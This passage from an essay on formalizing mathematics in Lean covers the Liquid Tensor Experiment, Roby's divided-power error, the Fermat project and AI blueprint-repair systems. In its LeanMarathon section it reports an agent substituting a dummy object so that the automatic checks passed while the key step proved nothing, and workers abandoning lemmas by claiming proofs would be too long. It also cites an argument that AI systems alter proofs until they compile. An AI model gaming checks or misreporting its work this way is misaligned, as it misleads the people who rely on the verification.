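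According to the Lean community's *lean liquid*, the team announced a proof of Theorem 9.4, the half that worried Scholze, on 28 May 2021, about four months after Commelin's post. The second half, which looked safe on paper, took until 14 July 2022. Its mathematics may not have been harder, since the team also had to build much of the necessary homological algebra in Lean. Still, an author's doubts about a proof can be a poor guide to how long each part will take to formalize.

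In a progress report in June 2021, Scholze wrote that the first half of the proof was correct apart from some small imprecisions, one of which had worried him for a day. The proof uses complexes, which are sequences of spaces connected by maps such that applying two consecutive maps gives zero. It needs a quantitative form of exactness, meaning that if the next map sends an element x to something small, x must be close to an element that comes from the previous space.

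The trouble arose with quotients. An element of a quotient space has many representatives in the original space, and its size is the infimum of their sizes, which may be smaller than the size of every representative. For example, if the representatives have sizes 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, the element has size 1, but every representative is larger. An argument that chooses a representative of the same size as the element can therefore fail.

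The remedy is to allow an arbitrarily small error, so the milestone theorem in the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* concludes that a system of complexes is "weak bounded exact". Scholze said the repair required only minor changes, but this was just the kind of oversight he had been afraid of. He had reason to worry about such details, because the argument leaves little slack in its constants and might have failed if they had been very different from the ones he claimed. The team also corrected a hypothesis in another lemma.

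### How the team replaced part of the machinery

Scholze's plan for computing the Ext groups used a Breen–Deligne resolution, which describes an abelian group A by formal sums of elements of A and its powers. The first map sends the formal symbol [a] to a. It forgets the difference between [2 + 3] and [2] + [3], so the next term has to record the relation

[a + b] − [a] − [b]

for each pair (a, b). Later terms record relations among these relations. The usual proof that a suitable resolution exists relies on a theorem about the homotopy groups of spheres and gives no explicit formulas for the later terms. That is acceptable on paper, where one can cite the result, but inconvenient in Lean.

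Johan Commelin and his colleagues instead used a more elementary complex, which Saunders Mac Lane had studied decades earlier. This changed one of the main components of the proof but not the theorem. The complex's terms are formal sums of elements of A, A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on, and each map has an explicit formula. The complex is not a resolution, because some relations remain unaccounted for in the later terms. But these leftovers are also built from A, and an induction shows that they do not affect the conclusion about Ext groups.

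The plan relied on the existence of Breen–Deligne resolutions, which was true but would take a lot of work to formalize. The replacement was an improvement that became attractive because someone had to write out every step. Mathematicians working on paper had less reason to look for one.

### What Scholze learned about his own proof

Scholze admitted in the June report that he had not understood why his proof worked when he issued the challenge. In particular, he did not see why the argument had to leave the real numbers for a ring of Laurent series with integer coefficients. He found the explanation while the team was formalizing Gordan's lemma, which says that the integer points in a cone defined by finitely many rational inequalities are all sums of points from some finite list. The formalization required a good deal of convex geometry, and he realized that the main step of his proof turns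 a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

This is good evidence for Hamami and Morris's point that a list of lemmas can leave out the reasons for choosing them. Even one of the people who wrote the outline didn't know one of those reasons until he learned it from work on a lemma that mathematicians regard as routine.

The project also reversed the usual order of work. Participants mostly worked through Scholze's lecture notes in Lean and wrote up each argument for the blueprint after formalizing it. Scholze had expected them to break the proof into many small lemmas on paper first. Scholze, Commelin and Massot (2023) describe *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* as an edited and expanded version of his lecture notes. Someone who reads only the finished blueprint could easily assume that it guided all the work.

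### The mistake in the theory of divided powers

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, leads the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, for which he received a grant in 2024. At his suggestion, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández began to formalize divided powers, a technical tool in modern number theory.

Many formulas in algebra involve xⁿ/n!, but in some rings we cannot divide by n!. A divided power structure supplies substitutes γₙ(x) that obey the same rules, for example

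γₘ(x) γₙ(x) = C(m + n, m) γₘ₊ₙ(x),

where C(m + n, m) is a binomial coefficient. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean*, include the example of multiples of a prime p in the p-adic integers. There xⁿ/n! is always a legitimate value because xⁿ contains enough factors of p to cancel those in n!. With p = 5, for instance, 5⁵/5! is 625/24, whose denominator is not divisible by 5.

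Norbert Roby constructed the most general example, the universal divided power algebra, in 1965. In the simplest case it consists of sums of symbols T⁽ⁿ⁾, which behave like Tⁿ/n!, so that T⁽¹⁾ times T⁽¹⁾ is 2T⁽²⁾. The algebra is easy to define in general, but proving that the required ideal in it has a divided power structure is hard. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) reports that Roby's construction contained a mistake.

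Mathematicians use the universal algebra to define the divided power envelope, which Pierre Berthelot used to develop crystalline cohomology. Andrew Wiles and his collaborators used this theory and its successors, among other tools, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard wrote in December 2024 that, strictly speaking, the theory no longer had a valid published proof for the moment. But he was confident that someone could repair the proof, since mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology for decades without meeting a contradiction.

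Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already published a sketch of a different proof that avoids Roby's mistake. Roby's theorem was still true, so nobody had to change the results that depended on it.

The mistake probably survived, and did so little damage, because most arithmetic geometers treat these constructions as black boxes, as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández remark. People who use only the statement of a theorem seldom reread its proof, and replacing the proof doesn't affect them. Formalizing the replacement is still a substantial job, because a 15-page summary stands for more than 100 pages of detailed mathematics. By December 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written about 10,500 lines of new Lean code and still had to complete the divided power structure.

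In the abstract for his May 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard lists holes in old mathematics among the project's unexpected consequences (Buzzard, 2025). The hole in the theory of divided powers was less serious than the gap in Wiles's first proof, because Buzzard's colleagues could start from an existing alternative.

### The Fermat project in 2026

In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), Buzzard explains that he proposed only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, because the full proof takes thousands of pages. He follows a more modern route than Wiles did. In 2025 his group proved that a certain space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. The project could have assumed this result, which dates from the 1960s, but Buzzard wanted its main definitions in Mathlib.

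By April 2026 he had worked through a detailed reduction in lectures without finding anything that particularly worried him. He next planned a top-down blueprint, which would start from Fermat's Last Theorem and reduce it to simpler statements. He warned that contributors to this stage would probably need to be at least PhD students in number theory. Since the lemmas all come from known mathematics, his warning is direct evidence against assuming that a good outline makes its lemmas accessible to less skilled people.

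He also thought that missing definitions were a serious bottleneck for AI and saw no way to formalize the entire proof by 2029. Anthropic's AI agents completed a formalization of the entire proof about four months later. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026 and produced 29,511 theorems. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier one on regular primes.

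Buzzard compiled and checked the code himself. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and works for prime exponents of 17 and above. The earlier project on regular primes covers the remaining cases, because the smallest irregular prime is 37. He thinks the result shows what AI can now formalize but adds essentially nothing to our understanding of the mathematics.

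His own project therefore continues. He still has to contribute definitions from modern number theory to Mathlib and write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. The August proof provides neither, since it takes a different route and is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

It was also hard to estimate how long a lemma would take in this run, even though the proof was known. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. On the tenth day, a step that the agents had expected to take weeks took just over two hours because an earlier proof already contained its difficult part. These examples come from selected excerpts, so they do not show how often the estimates were wrong, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematical claims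 in them.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers. Some intermediate results were narrower than their published versions, for example because they covered only the elliptic curves the proof needs. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the literature. But a narrower result can avoid an error in the general one, so his comparison does not show that every theorem in those papers is correct.

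### How far the damage spread

We can sort failures by how much people had to change. The smallest repairs add a missing hypothesis or correct a constant. Larger ones keep the lemma but replace its proof. If that isn't enough, people may have to change the outline, including its definitions, or the main theorem.

The table applies this sorting to ten cases from projects described so far. It includes both false lemmas and lemmas that were unexpectedly hard or awkward. It omits the false statements that AI agents wrote and corrected during the August run, because those did not come from a human outline. It also omits Hales's decision to rebuild the Flyspeck proof around Marchal's cells, because he was adopting a better idea rather than responding to a failed lemma.

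| What had to change | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis or constant | Measurability assumptions in PFR; overlapping cubes and Hölder functions in Carleson; quotient norms and one lemma's hypothesis in the Liquid Tensor Experiment | 5 |
| The proof of a lemma | Roby's theorem on divided powers; the smallest cubes in Carleson | 2 |
| The outline | The replacement for Breen–Deligne resolutions; the return to a standard definition in Carleson; the hardest refutation in Equational Theories | 3 |
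| The main theorem | None | 0 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. The repair for the smallest cubes in the Carleson project also changed some lemma statements, but the lemmas kept the same roles in the argument. The PFR entry combines several omissions of the same kind. If we counted every missing assumption separately, the first row would be much longer.

The outline stayed intact in seven of the ten cases, and no main theorem changed. This fits the outline view's prediction that a good planner's mistakes should need only local repairs. It is also evidence against a strong form of Lakatos's account, in which failed lemmas regularly force people to revise the theorem. But the sample consists mostly of accepted results, whose theorems were unlikely to change. Even Buzzard, who describes himself as unusually suspicious of the literature, was 99.9 per cent sure that the proof of Fermat's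 Last Theorem was sound.

The proportions are not estimates of a true rate either. People are more likely to write about a mistake that took a week to fix than one that took ten minutes, and a project that collapses may never produce a retrospective. Developers can also find mistakes that nobody had mentioned, as when LeanArchitect exposed errors in human blueprints. And we rarely know how many lemmas people checked without finding a problem. The Carleson blueprint has 179 lemmas, for example, but the table includes only the four cases its authors chose to explain.

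A better sample would be recent papers chosen at random, with every correction recorded as people or AI systems formalize them. Buzzard expects something close to this as formalization gets faster. He is particularly interested in papers that rely on results "known to the experts", because a computer check will reveal exactly what those papers assume. Such papers are more likely to contain false statements than the famous theorems that people have mostly formalized so far.

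### What the failures show about discovery

By the test of first appearance, most of these repairs contain little discovery. Adding a missing measurability assumption, for example, is necessary but gives no new reason to believe the theorem. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is an exception. Mac Lane's complex was old, but its use in this proof was new and arose after Scholze's outline was on record. Scholze's explanation of why the proof works also arose during the formalization. If the outline is whatever was on record when work on a lemma began, both ideas came from the lemma work, although the first then became part of a revised outline.

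The divided powers case resembles a withholding test, because the mistake invalidated Roby's proof but not his statement. Specialists quickly replaced the proof, but they had a published sketch of another one. The case therefore does not show whether they could have found a proof unaided, or whether Roby's contained an essential discovery. A fair test would need a solver with no access to the later literature.

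To apply the failure test, we must distinguish a wrong proof from a wrong statement. Roby's mistake did little harm because his theorem was true. If the universal algebra had lacked the structure he claimed, crystalline cohomology would have needed a different foundation, and everything built on it might have had to change. Decades of use had tested Roby's statement, but the lemmas of a new outline haven't been tested this way, so their failures can do more damage.

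## False lemmas in outlines drafted by AI, and how they are repaired

When a language model drafts an outline, nobody has yet built on its lemmas or looked for counterexamples, since the lemmas may be only minutes old. AI systems that draft outlines therefore need ways to find false lemmas and repair the outline around them. These systems also log every failure, whereas mathematicians rarely publish the lemmas they had to abandon, so the logs are some of the best evidence about how often outlines fail and what it takes to fix them.

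### How sorry hides a false lemma

Suppose that someone drafts an outline for the infinitude of primes in a hurry and relies on a single lemma, that N! + 1 is always prime. Since N! + 1 is larger than N, the theorem follows at once:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem hasty_lemma (N : ℕ) : (N.factorial + 1).Prime := by
  sorry

theorem larger_prime (N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ N < p := by
  refine ⟨N.factorial + 1, hasty_lemma N, ?_⟩
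  have := Nat.self_le_factorial N
  omega
```

Lean accepts this file just as it accepts the correct outline. It correctly confirms that the theorem follows from the lemma, but it does not check the lemma. Trying the first few values of N would not expose the mistake either, because N! + 1 is 2, 2, 3 and 7 for N = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and these are all prime. The lemma first fails at N = 4, where 4! + 1 = 25 = 5 × 5.

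This counterexample leads to a formal disproof, a checked proof of the lemma's negation:

```lean
theorem hasty_lemma_is_false : ¬ ∀ N : ℕ, (N.factorial + 1).Prime := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 4) (by norm_num [Nat.factorial])
```

A formal disproof is much more informative than a failed proof attempt. If a prover runs out of time, the lemma may be false, or it may be true but too hard for that prover. A disproof establishes that the lemma is false, so the outline has to change.

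The smallest repair is to weaken the lemma to the claim that N! + 1 has a prime factor larger than N. This is true (for N = 4 the factor is 5), and the step that derives the theorem hardly changes. But the new lemma is as hard to prove as the theorem, so whoever proves it will probably split it into the factor lemma and the factorial lemma of the original outline. A false lemma may therefore need to be corrected and then split into easier parts.

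### Drafting, proving and refining a blueprint

The system described in *Goedel-Architect*, which a mostly Princeton-based team released in June 2026, automates both kinds of repair. It starts from a theorem's Lean statement and, optionally, an informal proof. A language model then drafts a blueprint as a single Lean file, with instructions to make each lemma nearly trivial given the lemmas it depends on and to include at most one or two new logical ideas in each.

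The Lean compiler checks that every statement is well formed, and a separate check confirms that the graph has no cycles and that every node leads to the main theorem. At this stage every proof is a placeholder, including the main theorem's. The draft is less tested than the hasty outline above because Lean has not even checked that the theorem follows from the lemmas.

The system next sends all the lemmas to provers that work in parallel. Each prover receives only its own lemma and the statements listed as that lemma's dependencies. It can run the compiler and search Mathlib, and if it finds a counterexample, it can prove the lemma's negation instead.

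A prover that gives up must write a report that does one of two things. If the statement seems wrong, the report suggests how to change it. If the statement seems true but too hard to prove, the report suggests helper lemmas that would make the proof manageable.

Another model call reads these reports and revises the whole blueprint. It can split, correct or drop a lemma, or change which lemmas a proof may use. The system keeps the proofs it already has, although a change to an earlier statement can invalidate a later proof. It then sends out the remaining lemmas again, and repeats this until it has proved everything or reached its limit.

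The main theorem never changes, because the system's task is to prove it exactly as stated. These experiments therefore cannot show whether, as Lakatos expected, a false lemma would have led a mathematician to revise the theorem.

On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition stated in Lean, the system solved 200 problems from its first outline and a total of 508 with up to 16 refinements. It used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no informal proofs. About three-fifths of the problems it solved needed at least one refinement. Each doubling of the number of refinements added roughly the same number of solved problems.

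Some of this gain might come from extra attempts at the lemmas rather than from better outlines. To test this, the researchers gave the same model the compiler and the Mathlib search but no blueprint, and let it try 200 randomly chosen problems 32 times each. It solved 109 of them, while the full system had solved 152 by its eighth refinement, so repeated attempts alone do not seem to explain the improvement. Having an outline also seems not to have been enough, since first outlines solved only 30 per cent of the whole benchmark, although the budgets were not equal.

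### Why the lemmas were false

Over the 16 rounds, the provers formally disproved between one and four lemmas on each of 292 problems, or 43 per cent of the benchmark. The true number of problems with false lemmas may be higher, because this count omits lemmas that were suspected to be false but not refuted. The result fits the prediction that false lemmas are common in outlines nobody has proved. Its relevance to discovery depends on why the lemmas were false.

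Problem A6 of the 1971 Putnam is to prove that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. One outline used the false lemma that every nondecreasing, integer-valued function satisfying f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n is a power function, f(n) = nᵏ. The zero function meets these conditions but is not a power function, because every power function equals 1 at n = 1. Setting m = n = 1 gives only f(1) = f(1)², so f(1) can be 0 or 1. In the next round, the system added the hypothesis f(1) = 1 and rebuilt the graph around the corrected lemma.

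This repair makes the lemma true on the positive integers, but not easy to prove. If c is nonnegative and every nᶜ is an integer, then nᶜ is a function of the kind the lemma describes, so the lemma gives nᶜ = nᵏ and therefore c = k. (A negative c is impossible, because 2ᶜ would lie strictly between 0 and 1.) The lemma is thus at least as strong as the problem it was supposed to help solve. The counterexample exposed a degenerate case that the draft had overlooked, but the main work remained after that case was fixed.

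The outline for Putnam 1989 A6, a problem about binary digits, contained a false lemma about the order in which Lean's Mathlib library lists digits. The lemma claimed that multiplying a number by two adds a zero to the end of its list of digits, as it does when we write numbers in binary. Mathlib lists the digits in reverse order, so the new zero comes at the beginning. It stores 5 as [1, 0, 1] and 10 as [0, 1, 0, 1]. After a prover found the counterexample n = 5, the system corrected the lemma and a similar one about multiplying by four. It also replaced a chain of later lemmas that relied on the wrong order.

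Neither counterexample led to a new mathematical idea, unlike the counterexamples to Cauchy's theorem on continuous limits. The 1989 case shows that a trivial mistake can force changes to many lemmas, so the number of changed declarations is a poor measure of how much mathematics anyone learned from a failure.

Putnam 1985 B1 is an example of the other diagnosis. The central lemma was that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget on low-level rewriting, but its report contained a workable argument. If there is only one nonzero coefficient, the polynomial is X⁵, whose only root is 0. Otherwise it is X⁵ + aXᵏ for some nonzero a, and there are three cases:

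- If k is 2 or more, X² divides the polynomial, so 0 is a repeated root.
- If k = 0, the polynomial X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- If k = 1, the polynomial is X(X⁴ + a), which has at most three integer roots.

In the next round the system turned these cases into separate lemmas, proved all of them and solved the problem. Judged by where it first appeared, the division into cases came from work on the lemma and only later became part of the outline. The cases are fairly routine, but a planner that received no feedback from the prover would not have had them.

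### Nine problems that needed an informal proof

If devising the outline is the creative part, supplying a strategy should help a system most on problems where it is stuck. *Goedel-Architect* includes a small test of this on nine competition problems, including three from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four from the 2025 Putnam. Without an informal proof, the system failed on every problem in 4 to 12 runs. The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write an informal proof of each problem to guide the first outline. The system solved all nine in a similar number of runs, with the other settings unchanged.

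They attribute the initial failure to the system being unable to work out the graph of lemmas from the formal statement alone. They point to problems whose parts interact, such as those about cyclic sums or tilings, where it is hard to see how to divide the argument. This is evidence for the outline view, since the provers failed at first but could prove the lemmas once the system had a better plan.

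But an informal proof contains arguments for the lemmas as well as an outline, and the drafting model writes a short proof sketch beside each lemma in the blueprint. A cleaner test would provide only the lemma statements. The choice of problems also helps explain the perfect score. The nine do not include the two IMO problems and one Putnam problem from 2025 that even the version of the system using informal proofs did not solve.

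### Repairing faults planted on purpose

When a real run fails, it can be hard to tell whether the outline, the prover or both were at fault. In *BlueprintRepair*, Khrulev (2026) avoided this problem by planting known faults in correct blueprints. He created 142 failed blueprints for theorems from miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems in Lean. In 91 of them, the outline has one fault, such as a false lemma, a missing hypothesis or an undeclared dependency. In another 39, the outline is sound, but a simple automatic prover cannot prove one of its nodes because the step is too large or the statement has an inconvenient form. The other 12 combine several faults.

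Khrulev compared three ways of editing the blueprint. In the first, which he calls typed editing, the model chooses from ten operations, such as weakening a lemma, adding a dependency or splitting a node in two. In the second, it replaces selected passages of the Lean file, and in the third, it rewrites the whole file. The table shows how many blueprints DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired in each way, with one attempt per blueprint.

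| Planted fault | Blueprints | Repaired in at least one way | Typed edits | Replaced passages | Whole file rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or too strong lemma | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Missing hypothesis | 30 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Missing dependency | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Unnecessary dependency | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Node that leads nowhere | 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
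| Sound node, too large a step | 31 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Sound node, inconvenient form | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Several faults | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 142 | 118 | 104 | 109 | 104 |

The success of a repair depended much more on the kind of fault than on the editing method. Of the 91 blueprints with a single fault in the outline, 84 were repaired by at least one method, including all those with a false lemma. Only 22 of the 39 blueprints with a sound outline and a missing proof were repaired by any method. In this setting, correcting an outline was usually easier than proving a lemma that was already correct.

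One of these sound outlines contained only the theorem that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. The model split it into a base case, 4 + 20 = 24, and an induction step, which works because

4ⁿ⁺² + 20 = 4(4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20) − 60.

Finishing the proof took five operations. Lean accepted the base case immediately, but the model needed three attempts at the induction step. Even this school exercise required both a better outline and a proof of the remaining step.

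The comparison makes repair look easier than it probably is in practice. The model is told at the start what is wrong, whereas a real system has to diagnose the fault itself. The blueprints are also small, with at most eight nodes. In 42 of the 104 successful rewrites and 38 of the 104 successful typed repairs, the model discarded the outline and the final file contains only the main theorem and a direct proof of it, so the model evidently did not need the lemmas for those problems.

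The three ways of editing differed more in cost than in the number of repairs. Replacing passages cost 1.30 times as much per repaired blueprint as typed editing, and rewriting the file cost 2.06 times as much. The three methods ranked the same by cost with a second, weaker model. These results fit the outline view's prediction that small changes should usually be enough, but Khrulev had planted mostly small, local faults.

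Khrulev also rejects a repair if a proof uses a lemma that the graph does not list as a dependency. Lean would accept the theorem, but anyone who used the graph to trace dependencies would miss one.

### Outlines drafted from research papers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, tested a system on two recent research papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to find both proofs. One paper concerns when certain rapidly converging series have irrational sums. The other concerns primitive sets, which are sets of integers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. People supplied the paper and the statements of the main theorems, and the system had to draft the blueprint and prove everything in it. Four kinds of AI agent divided the work:

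- The Blueprinter reads the paper and drafts the outline. It tries to keep the expected repair radius small.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the Lean version of each main theorem with the statement that people supplied, before any proving begins.
- A Worker takes one leaf lemma, checks that its statement makes sense in the argument, looks for counterexamples in small or extreme cases, and only then tries to prove it.
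- The Refiner reads the problems that the other agents report, compares the blueprint with the paper and repairs the affected part.

A Worker cannot change the Lean statement of its own lemma. Otherwise it could replace the lemma with one that is easier to prove but that the rest of the argument cannot use. It can add helper lemmas just before its own lemma, or report a fault and leave the repair to the Refiner.

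In three runs the system proved all seven main theorems. Its Lean files contain 258 proved lemmas and theorems, including the main ones, and no `sorry`.

The Workers found several false lemmas. One bounded a sum by an expression with a logarithmic factor, but its hypotheses allowed that factor to be zero while the sum stayed positive, so for some values the inequality became 1 ≤ 0. Another inequality reduced to 4/3 ≤ 2/3. In both cases the Refiner had to correct the hypotheses.

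Other statements were true in Lean but did not have their intended meaning. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. The sum of 1/p over all primes p diverges, so one can prove in Lean that it is "at most 1". Similarly, the first Lean version of one theorem about primitive sets would have held even for a divergent series. The system later added the condition that the series converges. No prover could have exposed this fault with a counterexample, because the statement was true. Someone had to compare it with the intended theorem in the paper. Counts of formal disproofs, like the one for PutnamBench, do not include faults of this kind.

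In the longest run, the Refiner made 32 repairs that it classified by cause. It traced 26 to differences between the blueprint and the paper and 6 to gaps in the paper itself. Most of the mistakes in the Carleson project likewise came from expanding the original paper into a blueprint. We learn little about how mathematicians discover theorems from a lemma that is false because an agent copied it badly, so we should check where the errors came from before treating the number of false lemmas in AI outlines as support for Lakatos.

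In the run on irrational sums, all 16 reported problems concerned either a bound on the tail of a series or a construction with nested intervals. Zhang and colleagues gave the same paper to Aristotle, a commercial AI prover, which stopped after 40 hours without proving the same two results. This agreement between the two systems supports the narrower version of the hard-lemma view, in which most of the difficulty lies in a few lemmas.

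Some repairs spread to other parts of the outline despite the effort to contain them. In the longest run, the Refiner reopened one lemma about the existence of a random process in ten rounds. It first combined several analytic facts into one statement so that later lemmas could use them easily. It later separated them to follow the paper's order, and this change broke four finished proofs. Over the whole run, changes of this kind forced the system to discard and restart 12 complete proofs.

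### Errors in the text being formalized

The run on irrational sums also found a real gap in the paper. The proof concerns a sequence of positive integers aₙ, and we call n a failure if aₙ < eⁿ. The proof picks an index R at which the sequence has a peak of a certain kind, then takes P to be the last failure before R. It assumes there are no failures from P + 1 to R + 1. The definition of P rules out failures from P + 1 to R − 1, and the choice of R rules out a failure at R + 1, but R itself may be a failure.

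A Worker noticed the unjustified step. The Refiner changed the peak-selection lemma to allow a failure at R and showed that the rest of the argument still works. The theorem stayed the same. This counts as a change to one lemma's statement under the classification used for human projects, although the lemma is part of the paper's analytic core.

The six gaps in the longest run mostly came from places where a paper omits standard work. One "routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and a claim justified with "an induction gives" became 22 nodes. For one main theorem, about 62 lines of text became roughly 84 nodes. Most of the expansion was in standard probability and analysis rather than in the number theory that the paper explains carefully. Deciding how to fill such gaps takes more than copying, even when specialists would regard the result as known.

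The Lean proof of the irrationality theorem verifies the repaired argument, not the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue more generally in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean file can compile even though the informal proof it supposedly translates is wrong, because an AI system can change the argument until it compiles. One of their examples is OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, whose Lean version they say does not correspond to the informal proof. If the Lean statement of the theorem is faithful, the theorem still has a valid proof, but checking whether the original author's idea worked requires comparing the two arguments.

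Errors can also enter before anyone writes any Lean. Kevin Buzzard described an example from his Fermat project in a July 2026 post on the Xena blog, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The example concerned finite flat group schemes. Roughly, these are groups defined by polynomial equations that keep the same size, counted with multiplicity, when we reduce the equations modulo a prime. For instance, the solutions of x³ = 1 form such a group under multiplication. Modulo 3, the equation becomes (x − 1)³ = 0, so the three solutions merge into one that counts three times.

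Buzzard wanted this theory in Lean, so he gave some classic papers to two AI systems, Fable and ChatGPT, and had them write an exposition in ordinary prose. The day before a workshop, he passed the document to Logos, whose tool was going to formalize it. The next day, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and they had an explicit counterexample. The exposition had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had read it without noticing the error. He corrected the document, and nothing was wrong with the underlying theory.

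Buzzard was struck that the AI had proved the argument wrong, rather than just reporting that it could not follow it. He called this "a much more powerful statement". A formal disproof has the same advantage over a failed proof attempt. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that an AI-written plan can contain false claims even after an expert has read it carefully. Lean has since gained some neighbouring theory from Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which, according to Xena, develops Fontaine theory to study flat deformations of Galois representations.

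### Repairing an outline without the original proof

In all of the LeanMarathon and Buzzard cases, the AI system could consult a proof or a theory that someone had already written. This access seems to matter a lot. In an earlier version of LeanMarathon, only the Blueprinter saw the paper on irrational sums, and the Refiner had to repair the blueprint without it. After about twelve days, the system had restarted the blueprint roughly eight times, reported 137 problems, and proved none of the four main theorems. Its file was more than 12,900 lines long and still contained 26 uses of `sorry`.

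Zhang and colleagues found that the Refiner had invented machinery not in the paper to handle difficult lemmas. Each round took the blueprint further from a working proof. When they restarted with a Refiner that could read the paper, the system finished in about three days, after 16 reported problems.

The comparison is close to a test of whether the system's own AI agents can repair an outline when the known proof is withheld. When the agent in charge of repairs could not see that proof, it did not find another one. But Zhang and colleagues changed a second rule at the same time. Workers in the earlier version could give up on a lemma by claiming that its proof would be too long, and they often did. Some of the improvement may be due to the new rule, which allows them to report only concrete faults.

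The system in *Goedel-Architect* solved 508 PutnamBench problems without receiving an informal proof, but this is limited evidence about unproved outlines. Competition setters choose problems that have short solutions, and the model may have seen published solutions to many of these in training. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the models' training data had been collected, so they could not have memorized its solutions. The system solved three of the six problems, each time with an informal proof from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even these problems had known solutions, and their statements were known to be true. An open conjecture may be false, so a system working on one would have to allow for the possibility that no repair of the outline can succeed.

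LeanMarathon failed differently on OpenAI's 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof depends on advanced number theory that Mathlib mostly lacked. The argument needed a number field, which is a kind of number system, but the Blueprinter used a dummy object instead. Lean accepted the definitions and the file passed all the automatic checks, but the key step proved nothing about actual number fields. The run stalled when later lemmas required properties that the dummy did not have.

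Other AI tools soon overcame this obstacle. In the passages skybrian quotes, Buzzard writes that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization on 26 June 2026. Alexeev had guided a new OpenAI model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, including the missing number theory. The informal disproof was by then about a month old, so Sol too was working from an existing argument.

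## How much a ready-made outline helps an AI prover

If most of a theorem's difficulty lies in its outline, an AI prover that fails on the bare statement should succeed once someone supplies the lemmas. Several teams have compared provers with and without this help. It eliminated anywhere from none to almost all of the failures, partly because the provers differed so much in how well they could use an outline.

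### Turning informal proofs into outlines

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison using the proof assistant Isabelle and the competition problems in miniF2F. In their method, a person or a language model writes an informal proof, the draft. A separate model, Codex, converts the draft into a formal sketch, which states intermediate claims but leaves their proofs open. An automated prover that is not a language model then tries to prove each claim.

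One of their examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square, which amounts to the identity

28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28.

The right-hand side is always positive. The sketch splits the calculation into claims that each take about a line of algebra, so the automated prover does not have to find the completing-the-square step.

On its own, the automated prover solved 20.9 per cent of the 244 test problems. It solved 39.3 per cent with sketches based on human proofs, and 38.9 per cent with sketches based on proofs drafted by the language model Minerva. Most of this gain remained when Codex wrote the sketches without an informal proof, with 34.0 per cent solved. Breaking the problem into claims therefore seems to have mattered more than having an informal proof to follow.

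The drafts did not have to be correct. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong. For 13 of these, the automated prover could find a proof by itself, so the draft hardly mattered. For the other 8, Codex had left out or corrected the bad steps.

One problem, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, was solvable with a Minerva draft but not with the human proof. It asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. Minerva's draft used two equations:

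21n + 4 = (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
14n + 3 = 2(7n + 1) + 1

A person might write that any common divisor of 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must divide 7n + 1, and therefore 1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that human proofs may leave gaps too large for the automated prover. If so, a machine can do poorly with an outline that works well for a person.

Provers trained on large collections of formal proofs soon overtook this method. In *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) report that two attempts to rebuild it in Lean solved at most 28 and 31 per cent of miniF2F. They blame Lean's weaker automated search. Their own version combined newer models with a trained prover for the individual steps, and solved 80.7 per cent without any human proofs.

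Other successors check and repair the sketch. *Hilbert* (2025) prompts a model to rewrite a sketch when one of its claims is wrong, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a model judge whether the lemmas make the problem simpler. By 2026, the system in *Goedel-Architect* solved 242 of the 244 test problems without an informal proof, so a supplied outline could have raised its score by at most two problems.

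### The same theorems with three kinds of help

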